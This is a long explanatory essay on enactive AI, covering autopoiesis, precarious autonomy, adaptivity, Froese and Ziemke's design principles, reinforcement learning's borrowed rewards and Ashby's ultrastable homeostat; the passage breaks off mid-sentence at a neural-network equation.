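# Enactive AI and machines that must maintain themselves to persist

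## What does it mean for something to exist only by maintaining itself?

Enactive AI is research in artificial intelligence and robotics that takes its aims from enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science. Enactivists hold that a living thing has a point of view because it exists only as long as it keeps producing and protecting itself. Researchers in enactive AI ask whether an artificial system could exist in the same way. Enactivism goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They argued against the view that a mind works by holding inner representations of a world that exists independently of it. They proposed instead, as Thompson explains in his blog post *The Enactive Approach*, that an organism's own activity brings forth a world of relevance, in which some things count as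 food, some count as danger and most hardly matter.

At ordinary temperatures, a cell has to keep working to remain a cell. If its chemistry stops, the membrane begins to leak, the concentration differences across it even out, and proteins break down without being replaced. Before long the cell no longer exists. A frozen cell can sometimes resume living because the cold halts its decay along with its chemistry. A robot's existence doesn't depend on its activity in this way. It can be switched off for a year and still be the same robot, with the same motors and the same program.

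### Jonas on metabolism

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who studied under Heidegger, built his account of life on this difference. According to *A Greater Freedom* (2013), a study of his thought, he sketched the main idea in letters to his wife while a soldier in the Second World War. In March 1944 he called freedom the guiding concept for interpreting life. *The Phenomenon of Life*, the book that grew out of the letters, appeared more than twenty years later.

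Jonas considered an organism's form free to the extent that it does not depend on any particular matter, a sense of freedom that has little to do with choice. A stone remains the same stone because it is made of the same stuff. An organism continually replaces its matter through metabolism and would die if the exchange stopped, so its matter cannot be what makes it the same organism over time. But it still needs matter, and must always find its next supply outside itself. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". Engines do not share it, because petrol passes through an engine and leaves the cylinders much as they were, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it.

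Jonas concluded that a thing that must keep obtaining matter has to be directed toward what lies outside it, such as food, and toward its own future. It must also be selective about what it takes in. Selectivity, he thought, requires inwardness, some capacity to be affected, however faint. Many readers do not accept this last step. *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (Marcos, 2023) sets out criticisms of applying the word "freedom" to organisms, and other critics object that Jonas read human experience into bacteria. His analysis of metabolism does not obviously depend on his claim about inwardness, though enactivists have generally wanted some version of both.

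In his view, an organism's persisting form shows that it has an identity but does not give it one, so he posited an inner identity at work behind the form. He did not explain how a collection of molecules could acquire such an identity.

### Autopoiesis and operational closure

Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana, working in Santiago in the early 1970s, proposed a more mechanical explanation. In their account, a living system is a network of processes that makes the components, including the boundary, that keep the network going. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production, and their usual example is the cell.

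In a handbook chapter, *The Enactive Approach* (2012), Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo describe how a cell's metabolism and its membrane depend on each other. Certain reactions inside the cell sustain themselves only while their catalysts stay close together. Without the membrane, the catalysts would drift apart in open water, and the reactions would run at a very different rate or not at all. The membrane is always deteriorating, and the reactions it encloses supply the materials for its repair.

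Autopoiesis in this form is a claim about chemistry, but Varela came to think that the same circular dependence occurs more generally. A nervous system's activity continually gives rise to further activity in the same network, although the system does not assemble itself from nutrients behind a membrane as a cell does. Varela saw something similar in the immune system. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela (1979) therefore kept the circular dependence but dropped the requirement that its products be molecules, and he called the broader idea organisational closure. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, describe it as a synthesis of ideas from Maturana, the psychologist Jean Piaget and the cyberneticians W. Ross Ashby and Heinz von Foerster. In 1987 Varela and Maturana renamed it operational closure, the term most enactivists now use.

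Di Paolo and Thompson define operational closure through a procedure. An observer selects some processes and interferes with them one at a time. If stopping process A makes process B stop, A enables B, and the observer draws an arrow from A to B. Milder influences get no arrow. For example, turning the dial on an air conditioner changes the temperature at which the room settles, whereas pulling the plug ends temperature regulation, and only the second shows an enabling relation. A set of processes is operationally closed when each one receives at least one arrow from another member and sends at least one to another member. Which processes are mapped depends on the observer's interests, but whether they form a closed set does not.

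A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Plants need sunlight but do nothing to sustain the sun, and their network is still closed. Rubin and colleagues find closure confused with feedback throughout the literature. In a feedback loop, signals circulate among parts that already exist, whereas the processes in a closed network depend on one another to continue at all. Thompson and Stapleton (2009), in *Making sense of sense making*, also require the processes to form a unity in whatever domain they exist and to determine how that unity can interact with the world.

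Engineers call a machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, "autonomous" if it runs without supervision. Enactivists use the word for a system that continually produces its own identity through operational closure, and they sometimes call this "constitutive autonomy" to keep the two senses apart.

### Precariousness

Closure alone is too weak a condition. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares, each of which updates its state by a fixed rule based on its neighbours' states. Once the grid settles into an equilibrium, each square stays the same because its neighbours do, so the dependencies form a closed network even though nothing in it is under threat. Di Paolo and Thompson use this example to argue for a second condition, precariousness, which means that each process in the closed network would stop or run down without the network's support.

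Precariousness adds a condition to closure. The arrows already show that one process stops when another does, but a precarious process stops without the network no matter what outside help it gets. Suppose a chemist drips ready-made lipids into a dish, and a membrane there holds together even after the metabolism inside it has ceased. The metabolism may have fed the membrane before, but the membrane is not precarious, because the added lipids now let it persist without the metabolism.

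A system that is both closed and precarious is always decaying and always repairing itself. Each of its processes tends to stop or, if unchecked, to destroy the whole system, and the other processes counteract that tendency. Di Paolo and Thompson call this a double negation. The system has to keep drawing energy and matter from its surroundings to hold off its own breakdown. Enactivists call closure under these conditions precarious autonomy, and they use it to judge whether a machine has anything of its own to lose.

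Di Paolo and Thompson also argue that no one can add precariousness to a system as a feature. A programmer can write a rule that lowers a simulated creature's energy at every step, but the rule will still be intact in memory when the energy reaches zero. In their view, a model of an autonomous system may therefore be useful, but it is not itself autonomous. They leave open whether a full model would have to be a material system. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) have since divided precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, which affects how anyone could test for it.

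### Adaptivity and sense-making

Varela and Andreas Weber, drawing on Jonas, thought that things matter to an autopoietic and precarious system because a system that produces itself has its own continuation as a purpose. Di Paolo objected in 2005 that autopoiesis yields only an all-or-nothing norm, which a system meets as long as it is producing itself. A starving cell meets this norm as fully as a well-fed one until it dies. The definition of autopoiesis alone therefore doesn't make hunger worse than plenty, or give a bacterium any reason to swim toward sugar while it still has reserves.

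Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis needed to be supplemented with adaptivity. The states in which a cell can go on producing itself can be pictured as a region with an edge, and the cell's present state as a point inside it, at a distance *d* from the edge. Autopoiesis depends only on whether the point is inside the region. By this all-or-nothing norm, two cells with the same *d* are doing equally well even if one is drifting toward the edge and the other is moving away from it. When an adaptive system's state comes close enough to the edge, the system distinguishes a shrinking *d* from a growing one and acts to make a shrinking *d* grow, so that the state does not cross the edge. Di Paolo's definition requires this only in some circumstances, so a fast poison can still kill an adaptive cell.

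An adaptive cell responds when it is heading toward the limits of what it can survive, so its situation can be better or worse while it is still alive. A cell that is merely tough, perhaps because its membrane is unusually thick, might survive many shocks without registering any of them. The limits of what a system can survive are called viability constraints. In a living cell they follow from the cell's own organisation, while in most machines a designer specifies them.

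Enactivists call the resulting behaviour sense-making, which means responding to the world in terms of what it means for one's own continuation. Their favourite example is again bacteria, many of which swim towards higher concentrations of sucrose and away from heavy metals. Thompson argues that sucrose is an attractant only in relation to a cell that lives on it, not because of its chemistry alone. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that this swimming often depends on metabolism, although biologists studied it for decades as though the two were unrelated. In some species, a substance that stimulates the same sensors as a nutrient does not attract bacteria that cannot metabolise it. In those species, at least, experiments can detect the link between value and self-maintenance.

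Value brings the possibility of failure. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that a bacterium can fail to climb a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. Some theorists with the same starting point resist even this notion of failure. Maturana did not think living systems had purposes, and *Living systems*, a comparison of his approach with the enactive one, discusses whether biology needs the language of purpose and valuation when the rest of natural science does without it.

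The table applies the definitions to four familiar things.

| | Operational closure | Precariousness | Adaptivity | Source of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: its parts last whether or not they regulate anything | No | No: it corrects the room's temperature, not a threat to itself | Whoever sets the dial |
| Candle flame | In a thin sense: heat vaporises wax, and burning vapour makes heat | Yes: each process stops without the other | No | Physics of combustion |
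| Robot that recharges itself | Only in its activity: driving leads to charging, which allows driving | Hardly: the body lasts, and a person can recharge it | In appearance: it turns back when charge runs low | Its designer |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own metabolism |

The flame comes closer to precarious autonomy than the robot does, which is a problem for anyone who expects the concept to track intelligence. Even so, a flame is not autopoietic, because it does not make its wick, its wax or a boundary for itself. Some philosophers of biology also require a self-maintaining system to have distinct parts that contribute in different ways, and a flame hardly qualifies. Nor does it do anything about a shortage of wax. The robot monitors its battery and acts before the charge runs out, as an adaptive system should, but it does not cease to exist when the battery is empty, and somebody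 chose the threshold at which it turns back. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) bases its design principles for enactive AI on two requirements, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, and a system must meet both.

### The minimal self

Research on selfhood in machines often starts from a different concept, the minimal self. This is the basic sense of being the subject of experience, and it requires no memories, life story or thought about oneself. In an influential 2000 paper, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher distinguished two aspects of it that psychologists have studied ever since. Ownership is the sense that this body, or this movement, is mine. Agency is the sense that I am causing the movement. The two usually occur together, but a person can have ownership without agency. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, for example, the patient feels her own arm rise without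 feeling that she raised it.

Enactivists tie the minimal self to a living body because such a body individuates itself. It generates and maintains the distinction between itself and everything else, and it would cease to exist if it stopped. They regard the boundary between a robot and its surroundings as largely a matter of convention, since an engineer may count the charging dock as part of the machine or leave it out. Because things can go well or badly for a living body, it already deals with the world from a perspective, and enactivists take the human sense of being a subject to be an elaborate development of that perspective. Not all of them conclude that every living thing has experiences. Thompson, for example, denies that self-production makes a bacterium conscious.

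## What does the enactive AI programme ask engineers to build?

When Froese and Ziemke published their programme in 2009, many roboticists had accepted that intelligence needs a body. In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that kept no detailed internal map of their surroundings. The sensors drove the motors, the motion changed what the sensors picked up, and useful behaviour came out of this loop. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Many who followed him into "embodied AI" thought the loop also answered an old complaint that the symbols inside a computer mean something only to its users.

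Froese and Ziemke agree that an agent needs such a loop. They deny that having one makes a robot's goals its own.

### The complaint about embodied robots

Very simple devices can sense and act in a closed loop. A thermostat does this, and so does a homing torpedo, which corrects its course whenever its target moves. Jonas discussed the torpedo in his critique of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and feedback. He concluded that connecting sensing to movement, however well it is done, does not make the purpose the torpedo serves its own.

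Roboticists often add a value system, an internal signal that marks some outcomes as good or bad and so steers behaviour or learning. The psychologist Domenico Parisi, for example, described a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke grant that these inputs change what the robot does, but only an observer takes them to be about hunger and thirst. An engineer could relabel the hunger input "channel 7" and the robot would behave exactly as before. On their analysis, a value system complicates the route from sensors to motors, but the goal still belongs to the designer.

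An animal's hunger is also a signal that alters behaviour, but Froese and Ziemke answer that this signal belongs to a body that will stop existing if the animal doesn't act on it. They call the robot's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". In a footnote they concede that existing in the organism's way does not logically entail having a perspective, and they ask readers to judge the proposed link by how coherent the resulting theory is. The case for building such systems, instead of better robots of the familiar kind, depends largely on that link.

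Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, had recently called the embodied approach a failure too. He argued that for things to matter to a machine as they do to people, its program would need a detailed model of a human body and human motives, which nobody could write. Froese and Ziemke accept that such a model is not feasible, even for the simplest organism. They add that a perfect copy of a body would not explain why having a body makes anything matter. They would rather find the conditions under which things matter to any agent, then build the simplest system that meets them.

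### Two requirements and a robot on a table

Froese and Ziemke argue that constitutive autonomy is necessary for intrinsic purpose, which belongs to the system itself and not to its maker or user, and that adaptivity is necessary for sense-making. Constitutive autonomy alone gives only the all-or-nothing norm that Di Paolo had criticised, and adaptivity makes that norm graded. They do not claim that the two conditions together are sufficient for agency, and they expected work on emotion and social life to add more.

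Adaptivity looks much easier to engineer than the other requirement, so engineers might want to build it alone. Whether they can depends on a dispute with Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who proposed in 2004 that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. They deliberately left "viability constraint" vague so that it could apply to machines. Their example was an imaginary robot on a table top that must keep moving without falling off the edge. The robot does not produce itself, but by their definition it is cognitive as long as it keeps moving and stays on the table. They concluded that cognition does not require autopoiesis.

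Froese and Ziemke respond by imagining that the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The definition now makes the robot cognitive while it is on the left and non-cognitive once it crosses the middle, even though the robot itself has not changed and the crossing matters only to the experimenter. Writing the rule into the robot's program would not help, because the experimenter would still have chosen it.

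Froese and Ziemke also object to Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action as an interaction that changes the nearby environment or the system's relation to it. A draught that pushes the robot across the table also changes that relation, so we cannot tell from the definition whether the robot or the draught acted. Di Paolo had distinguished being coupled to an environment from regulating that coupling, and had called only the regulation "behaviour". But to credit the regulation to the robot, we must first be able to say where the robot ends and its surroundings begin, on grounds other than an observer's convenience. Froese and Ziemke think that only a system that constitutes its own identity provides such grounds, so they hold that sense-making requires constitutive autonomy as well as adaptivity.

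The added rule is a good objection to a definition that allows any constraint. It is a weaker objection to the original example, because falling off a table can wreck a robot, which leaves it worse off in a way that being on the wrong half of the table does not. The argument shows that a viability constraint must be connected in some way to the system that obeys it, but not that self-production is the only connection that would suffice.

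### Designing the conditions for an agent

Froese and Ziemke turn the two requirements into two design principles. The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description, and it must be able to regulate its ongoing sensing and acting in relation to a viability constraint.

The principle includes the phrase "at some level of description" because the same equipment can look autonomous or not depending on which processes an observer picks out. Froese and Ziemke judge that EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest food, does not produce itself. But its foraging and its energy supply could come to depend on each other, and then its pattern of activity might be autonomous even though its hardware is not. They also admit that nobody knew how to detect an autonomous system in so abstract a domain. In chemistry, a membrane at least shows an investigator where to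 look, but an engineer who followed the principle outside chemistry might succeed without being able to tell.

The regulation principle leaves "viability constraint" as open as Bourgine and Stewart did, but for a practical reason. If the designer supplies the constraint, researchers can study adaptive regulation on its own with existing methods, for instance in controllers that change their own connections to keep their activity within bounds. If the constraint has to come from the system's own identity, researchers have to satisfy the identity principle before they can satisfy the regulation principle.

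Froese and Ziemke call generating an identity the hard problem of enactive AI. In embodied robotics, an engineer builds an agent and places it in an environment, and the behaviour emerges from the interaction of the two. Froese and Ziemke ask engineers to start instead with an environment in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves in the desired way. They call this second-order emergence because the agent has to emerge before its behaviour can.

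The demand appears to exclude explicit design, because an engineer who specifies the parts and draws the boundary has already given the machine its identity. They think it also excludes artificial evolution, though evolution might seem to avoid the designer's involvement. In evolutionary robotics, a program generates many candidate controllers, scores each on a task, and copies the best with random changes, repeating this over many generations. The experimenter writes the scoring rule and decides in advance what counts as a candidate. Thompson had made a corresponding point about biology, arguing that natural selection cannot explain how organised individuals first arise, since it needs individuals that already reproduce. Artificial evolution therefore cannot give a system an identity of its own if it doesn't already have one.

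This argument concerns only the origin of self-producing individuals. It does not rule out selection improving them once they exist, as happened with bacteria. The ban on explicit design is hard to state exactly. Froese and Ziemke want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent, but a designer who chooses the chemistry, the temperature and the supply of raw materials still influences it a good deal. They do not say how indirect the influence must be. Some philosophers also doubt that being designed stops a thing from having ends of its own.

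Froese and Ziemke expect self-maintaining machines to have what they call holistic robustness. An ordinary regulator protects one quantity but not itself. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm but can't repair its own corroding contacts. Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as one that regulates its own organisation. The regulating mechanism is part of that organisation, so the system maintains it too. Froese and Ziemke had no working machine to demonstrate this benefit, and they acknowledge that engineers usually have good reason to want a device that, unlike an autopoietic system, does not fall apart when the power fails.

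Froese and Ziemke also expect their principles to help with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to pick out what is relevant without checking everything it knows. A self-producing system would not have to search neutral facts for relevant ones, because it would deal with its surroundings only as they affected its continued existence. Adaptivity would then let it cope when the context changed. In 1991 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected that the same failure can call for different remedies in different situations, so a machine of this sort may lack the information to choose one if it registers only that something has gone wrong. Froese and Ziemke quote the objection and offer Ashby's work on adaptation only as a first step toward an answer.

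### Six types of system

Froese and Ziemke sorted existing work into two types of system. Type I systems exist whether or not they do anything, while Type II systems exist only through their own activity. Each type has three grades. At grade *a* a system interacts only minimally with its environment, at grade *b* it has a loop of sensing and acting, and at grade *c* it also regulates that loop to stay viable.

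Their examples of Type Ib run from the light-seeking "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built around 1950 to Brooks's robots and most of what followed. One of their examples of Type Ic is a simulation by Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey, in which a robot had to find food that lay either up or down a temperature gradient, depending on the environment. The best evolved robot learned which way to go, improved over successive trials, and reversed the association when the environment changed, all while the connection strengths in its neural network stayed fixed. The model neuron that reacted most slowly seemed to keep track of which environment the robot was in. But artificial evolution had selected the robots for this ability, so the result does not show that they could cope with a disruption unlike any in their history.

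The Type II examples come from artificial life, the field that studies life by trying to synthesise it. Besides their table robot, Bourgine and Stewart had published a mathematical model of a cell that repairs its own membrane. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki had simulated a cell that moves toward its raw material as a by-product of repairing its membrane.

| Type | How it exists | How it deals with its environment | Example |
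|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | Whatever it does | Hardly at all | Expert system that answers a user's queries |
| Ib | Whatever it does | Through a loop of sensing and acting | Grey Walter's tortoises; Brooks's robots |
| Ic | Whatever it does | Regulates the loop within limits that a designer or artificial evolution sets | Izquierdo and Harvey's simulated forager |
| IIa | By producing itself | Hardly at all | Bourgine and Stewart's model cell |
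| IIb | By producing itself | Through a loop of sensing and acting | Ikegami and Suzuki's moving cell |
| IIc | By producing itself | Regulates the loop within limits that arise from its own organisation | No artificial example in 2009 |

A Type IIc system would have to produce its own sensors, its own means of acting and the mechanism that connects them. Froese and Ziemke wrote that nobody had yet made one, and suggested starting from Ikegami and Suzuki's simulated cell. A fixed number determines how readily pieces drop out of the cell's membrane, and a higher value makes the cell rounder and quicker to follow a gradient. If the cell's own processes could change this number, the cell could regulate its movement. Froese and Ziemke did not know what conditions would lead such regulation to arise without someone building it in. Brooks had advised AI researchers to understand insects before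 people, but Froese and Ziemke thought even insects might be too ambitious a starting point and proposed bacteria instead.

The two artificial examples of Type II in the table are models that run on paper or in a computer. Froese and Ziemke describe them as meeting the identity principle, but report that enactivists disagree about whether a model of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous. They value models as aids to explanation, not as replicas. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that such a model is not itself autonomous, which would move both examples out of Type II. On their view, only wet chemistry, which the 2009 paper largely leaves aside, could have filled the Type II rows.

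Type I work still has a place in the programme. Randall Beer, who studies simple simulated agents, pointed out that an animal's behaviour is worth studying only while the animal is alive. A modeller can therefore take self-production for granted and represent death as a limit that ends the simulation when crossed. This is a reasonable way to study behaviour, but it cannot explain how an agent comes to have a limit of its own, because the modeller imposed this one.

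### Broader uses of the name

Hardly any enactive AI existed in 2009 if the term covers only systems that generate their own identity. The term originally had a broader meaning. In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch presented Brooks's robots as an example of enactive AI, and even as a fully enactive approach, because the robots worked without representing the world. Froese and Ziemke thought that by 2009 many researchers would no longer call the robots fully enactive, since they lacked both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. They also accepted a looser sense of enactive AI that includes any artificial system that enactive cognitive science can both inform and learn from.

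Another source of the looser meaning is a theory of perception by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. They held that to perceive is to have mastered sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensations change as one moves. When the eyes turn left, for instance, objects shift to the right in the visual field. The theory deals mainly with skill and very little with how organisms stay alive. Noë called it enactive, and many readers learned the word from him.

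The most recent proposal called enactive AI draws on both traditions. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) base their version on experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. They examine how far reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, already matches these four ideas. Richard Sutton helped found that field.

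Reinforcement learning matches the enactive view of experience best, because a reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting, whereas a system trained on labelled examples depends on data that people have collected for it. It matches the enactive view of action and perception less well, because most learners still process an observation first and choose an action afterwards. Rafiee and Sutton show what they think is missing with a borrowed example of a system that has only watched videos of traffic lights. It may predict green, yellow and red correctly, but it has learned nothing about how to stop the traffic or find the fault if the light breaks. They also find that robotics often treats the body as a device for carrying out decisions made elsewhere, although its shape and materials help determine what a robot can perceive.

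Their discussion of autonomy comes closest to the concerns of the 2009 paper. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and separately where its standards come from. A classifier trained on labelled pictures does not evaluate itself and has no standards of its own. A planner can check whether it has reached a goal that someone specified. A controller can measure at every moment how far it is from a target. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by its consequences, including delayed ones. In the usual formulation it learns to make the expected value of

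*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

as large as possible, where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards after successive actions and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The evaluation is the agent's in the sense that the agent carries it out. But somebody else wrote the function that assigns the rewards.

Rafiee and Sutton place large language models among the systems that can do neither, because the models learn by imitating human text. That is true of the first stage of training. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and to that extent the models belong one step further along, though the same question of who supplied the reward remains unanswered.

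Froese and Ziemke would count a reward function as one more value system. The same objection applies even if the reward depends on survival. If a robot receives +1 for every minute its battery holds charge, it can learn to recharge, but with the sign reversed the same algorithm would learn to run the battery flat, and nothing in the robot itself favours either behaviour. Some researchers have tried to make rewards less dependent on the task, for example by rewarding an agent for getting better at predicting the results of its actions. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress, but conclude that no existing method gives an agent norms that arise from its own organisation.

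The two programmes therefore agree about what current AI lacks, but not about whether researchers should wait until they can build it. Froese and Ziemke explain what would make a goal a system's own and why adding another module would not. However, their strict definition excludes nearly all working AI, and the systems that meet it do very little. Rafiee and Sutton give researchers something to do with the agents they have, such as letting them learn continually from their own activity. But they do not explain why success should matter to the agent, and they acknowledge that their concepts are not yet precise enough to test. One question they leave open is whether an artificial agent that maintained itself would be maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned competence.

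Learned competence may be the least obvious of these candidates and the most interesting. A neural network that learns new tasks can overwrite old skills, so a skill may last only if the agent keeps practising it. But a saved copy would preserve the skill without practice.

*Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) relaxes the standard further. It treats enaction as an organisational constraint, under which a system should monitor and regulate whatever keeps it coherently coupled to its environment. It expressly makes no claim about experience or full biological embodiment. This standard is probably useful, but an ordinary program with a good monitor might meet it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) takes the body's sensing of its own internal state as a model for AI. Consistent with the 2009 diagnosis, it finds that most artificial systems still pursue objectives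 set from outside, whereas organisms regulate themselves by limits that they generate.

### Could meaning make any difference?

Froese later came to think that the strict programme had its own problem. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) remain unconvinced that deep neural networks or cognitive robotics have solved the problem of meaning. They still hold that things are meaningful to living beings because those beings are adaptive, self-producing and precarious, but they no longer accept that this explains how meaning could affect what an agent does.

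When a bacterium swims toward sugar, a biochemist could in principle trace each step from the sugar molecule at the receptor to the motor that turns the flagellum. If those steps fully determine the movement, the fact that sugar is good for the bacterium seems to play no part in causing it. The bacterium would swim in the same way if nothing meant anything to it. Froese and Taguchi call this the impotence of meaning. It would apply equally to a Type IIc machine, since an engineer could trace the machine's chemistry in the same way.

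Their remedy is to revise the concept of nature so that physical events at the scale of living things are not fully determined, which leaves room for meaning to influence them. They regard this as a small conceptual step for scientists who already work with unpredictable systems, although they grant that its implications are profound. The step looks larger than that, because an unpredictable system such as the weather can still be modelled deterministically. And if some events in a cell were undetermined, they would still need to explain how the sugar's value to the cell, rather than chance, settled what happened. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami have since tried to connect the efficacy of meaning more closely with uncertainty.

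Many philosophers would reject the remedy because they do not accept the problem. A key opens a lock because of its shape, even though the shape is not an extra force and a full account of the atoms in both would never need the word "shape". Meaning might depend on an organism's organisation in a similar way, and then a deterministic cell could still act as it does because sugar is good for it. This reply would not satisfy Froese and Taguchi, who want meaning to play a role in its own right. If they are right to want this, satisfying both of the 2009 principles would not be enough, because a machine would also have to run on physical processes that leave some of its behaviour undetermined.

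## Can a machine stay viable by rewiring itself?

Long before Froese and Ziemke stated their regulation principle, Ashby's homeostat of 1948 changed its own connections to keep within limits he had set. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) used the machine to argue that a brain could be entirely mechanical and still learn. One of the book's examples of learning is a kitten that may at first spit at a fire, dab at it or walk almost into it, but later sits where the heat is moderate.

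Ashby counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within limits. These are quantities its survival depends on, such as body temperature. He asked how a cat's nerve cells could become connected so that the cat sits in the right place by a fire, even though no nerve cell ever comes into contact with the fire. No one specifies the connections, and whether any one of them is right depends on all the others.

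### Four magnets and a second feedback

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The machine has to keep each magnet near its central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle. The voltage controls a valve, which puts out a current roughly proportional to that angle. The current runs to coils beside the other three magnets and turns them, and a fourth coil lets each unit act on itself. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the four angles, the turning force on magnet 1 is roughly proportional to

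*a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄

and the other magnets obey similar formulas. A switch fixes the sign of each *a*, and a variable resistor fixes its size. With some values the magnets return to the centre whenever someone pushes them. With others they swing outward faster and faster.

So far this is ordinary feedback, and the machine is stable or unstable depending on how its builder set it. Ashby added another, slower loop. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and drives a stepping switch to the next of its 25 positions. Each position gives the unit different connection values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. If the magnet is still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch steps again. Once the magnet comes back, the switch stays where it is. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 (25⁴) combinations.

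Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It discards every arrangement that lets a magnet cross its limit and keeps the first that does not. No component measures how good an arrangement is or works out which to try next. Ashby compared the process with natural selection, in which organisms that die before breeding leave no descendants. Similarly, an unstable arrangement causes its own replacement.

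In one demonstration he coupled two units. He set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and unit 1's stepping switch set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first the pair was stable. When he pushed magnet 2 upward on the chart, magnet 1 also moved upward, and both returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection he controlled. The loop now amplified deviations instead of correcting them, and the magnets moved past their limits. Unit 1's switch stepped once, and the new position happened to restore stability. When he pushed magnet 2 upward again, magnet 1 moved downward, because the switch had reversed the return connection and cancelled his reversal. He reversed his own connection a second time, and the switch needed three steps to restore stability.

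An ordinary automatic pilot cannot rewire itself. If a mechanic connected it backwards to the ailerons, the hinged flaps that make an aircraft roll, it would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would then change its connections until it held the plane level, provided it found a suitable setting in time.

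Ashby also tried disturbances that he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable but soon found new settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new settings had relied on it.

### The cost of searching blindly

Ashby wanted to copy the brain, including its faults, so he counted some of the homeostat's failures in its favour. It cannot avoid a danger that arrives without warning, but neither could a pike that kept hitting a glass plate while chasing minnows. This is weak evidence that the homeostat resembles a brain, since almost anything that learns by trial and error would fail in the same situations. Ashby treated other failures as real differences. The homeostat has no partial successes, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs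 day by day. The homeostat also usually loses its adaptation to an old situation when it adapts to a new one, but a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

Ashby thought the most serious difficulty was the slowness of the search. The homeostat can find one setting that suits two alternating situations, which he demonstrated by repeatedly reversing a switch until the machine settled on values that were stable either way. But if a random setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given situation, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting for one, then finding a setting that suits *N* situations at once takes about 10^(*N*−1) seconds. At that rate, three situations take about 100 seconds and twenty take about 3.2 billion centuries.

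Adding interdependent parts also lengthens the wait for stability. Suppose each of *N* variables has a probability *p* of becoming stable in any second. If all must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/*p*^*N* seconds. With a thousand variables and *p* equal to one half, the wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If the variables can settle one after another, each staying stable while the next searches, the wait is only *N*/*p*, or 2,000 seconds. (Ashby printed 8 minutes, which does not match his formula.) If they all search separately at the same time, most settle within a few seconds.

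Ashby's answer was therefore to let a large system adapt part by part. He cited an experiment in which a sea anemone learned to reject filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth, then had to learn this again on the other. A system divided into parts can adapt by degrees and keep the adaptations it has already found. But parts that never affect one another cannot co-ordinate, as the parts of a brain often must, so Ashby proposed that the brain's parts interact at some times and are independent at others. A learner driver, for instance, tends to swerve when changing gear, whereas an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering. Ashby spent much of the rest of the book on partly connected systems.

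The effect of a network's size depends on how strongly its units disturb one another. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, simulated fully connected homeostats with between 4 and 50 units, running 1,000 of each kind. Each unit had to keep its output between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, a unit that failed drew new random strengths for its incoming connections. Larger networks were then less likely to settle, and some units never could, because the fixed curve that turned their input into output did not pass through the permitted range. In the other version, units that failed drew new random curves instead, and the networks settled much faster, typically within about 30 time steps.

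In the networks that redrew their curves, individual units were slightly more likely to be within range in a large network than in a small one, although whole networks still took longer to settle. When a unit has many inputs, each one affects it less, so a settled unit is less likely to become unstable when another unit changes. Ashby's estimates of extremely long waiting times came from assuming that all the parts had to stabilize at once, whereas Williams's units could settle more or less separately.

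### A robot with its eyes swapped

People who wear goggles that swap left and right move clumsily at first, but with enough practice they can move normally again. In 2000 Di Paolo simulated a robot that faced the same problem. *Adaptive Systems*, a set of lecture slides (Di Paolo, 2006), traces the idea to J. G. Taylor, one of the few people to apply Ashby's framework in psychology. The simulated robot had a circular body with two well-separated light sensors, and its task was to approach a series of lamps.

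A continuous-time recurrent neural network controlled the robot. In such a network, neurons can form loops and their activity changes smoothly over time. The standard equation for neuron *i* is

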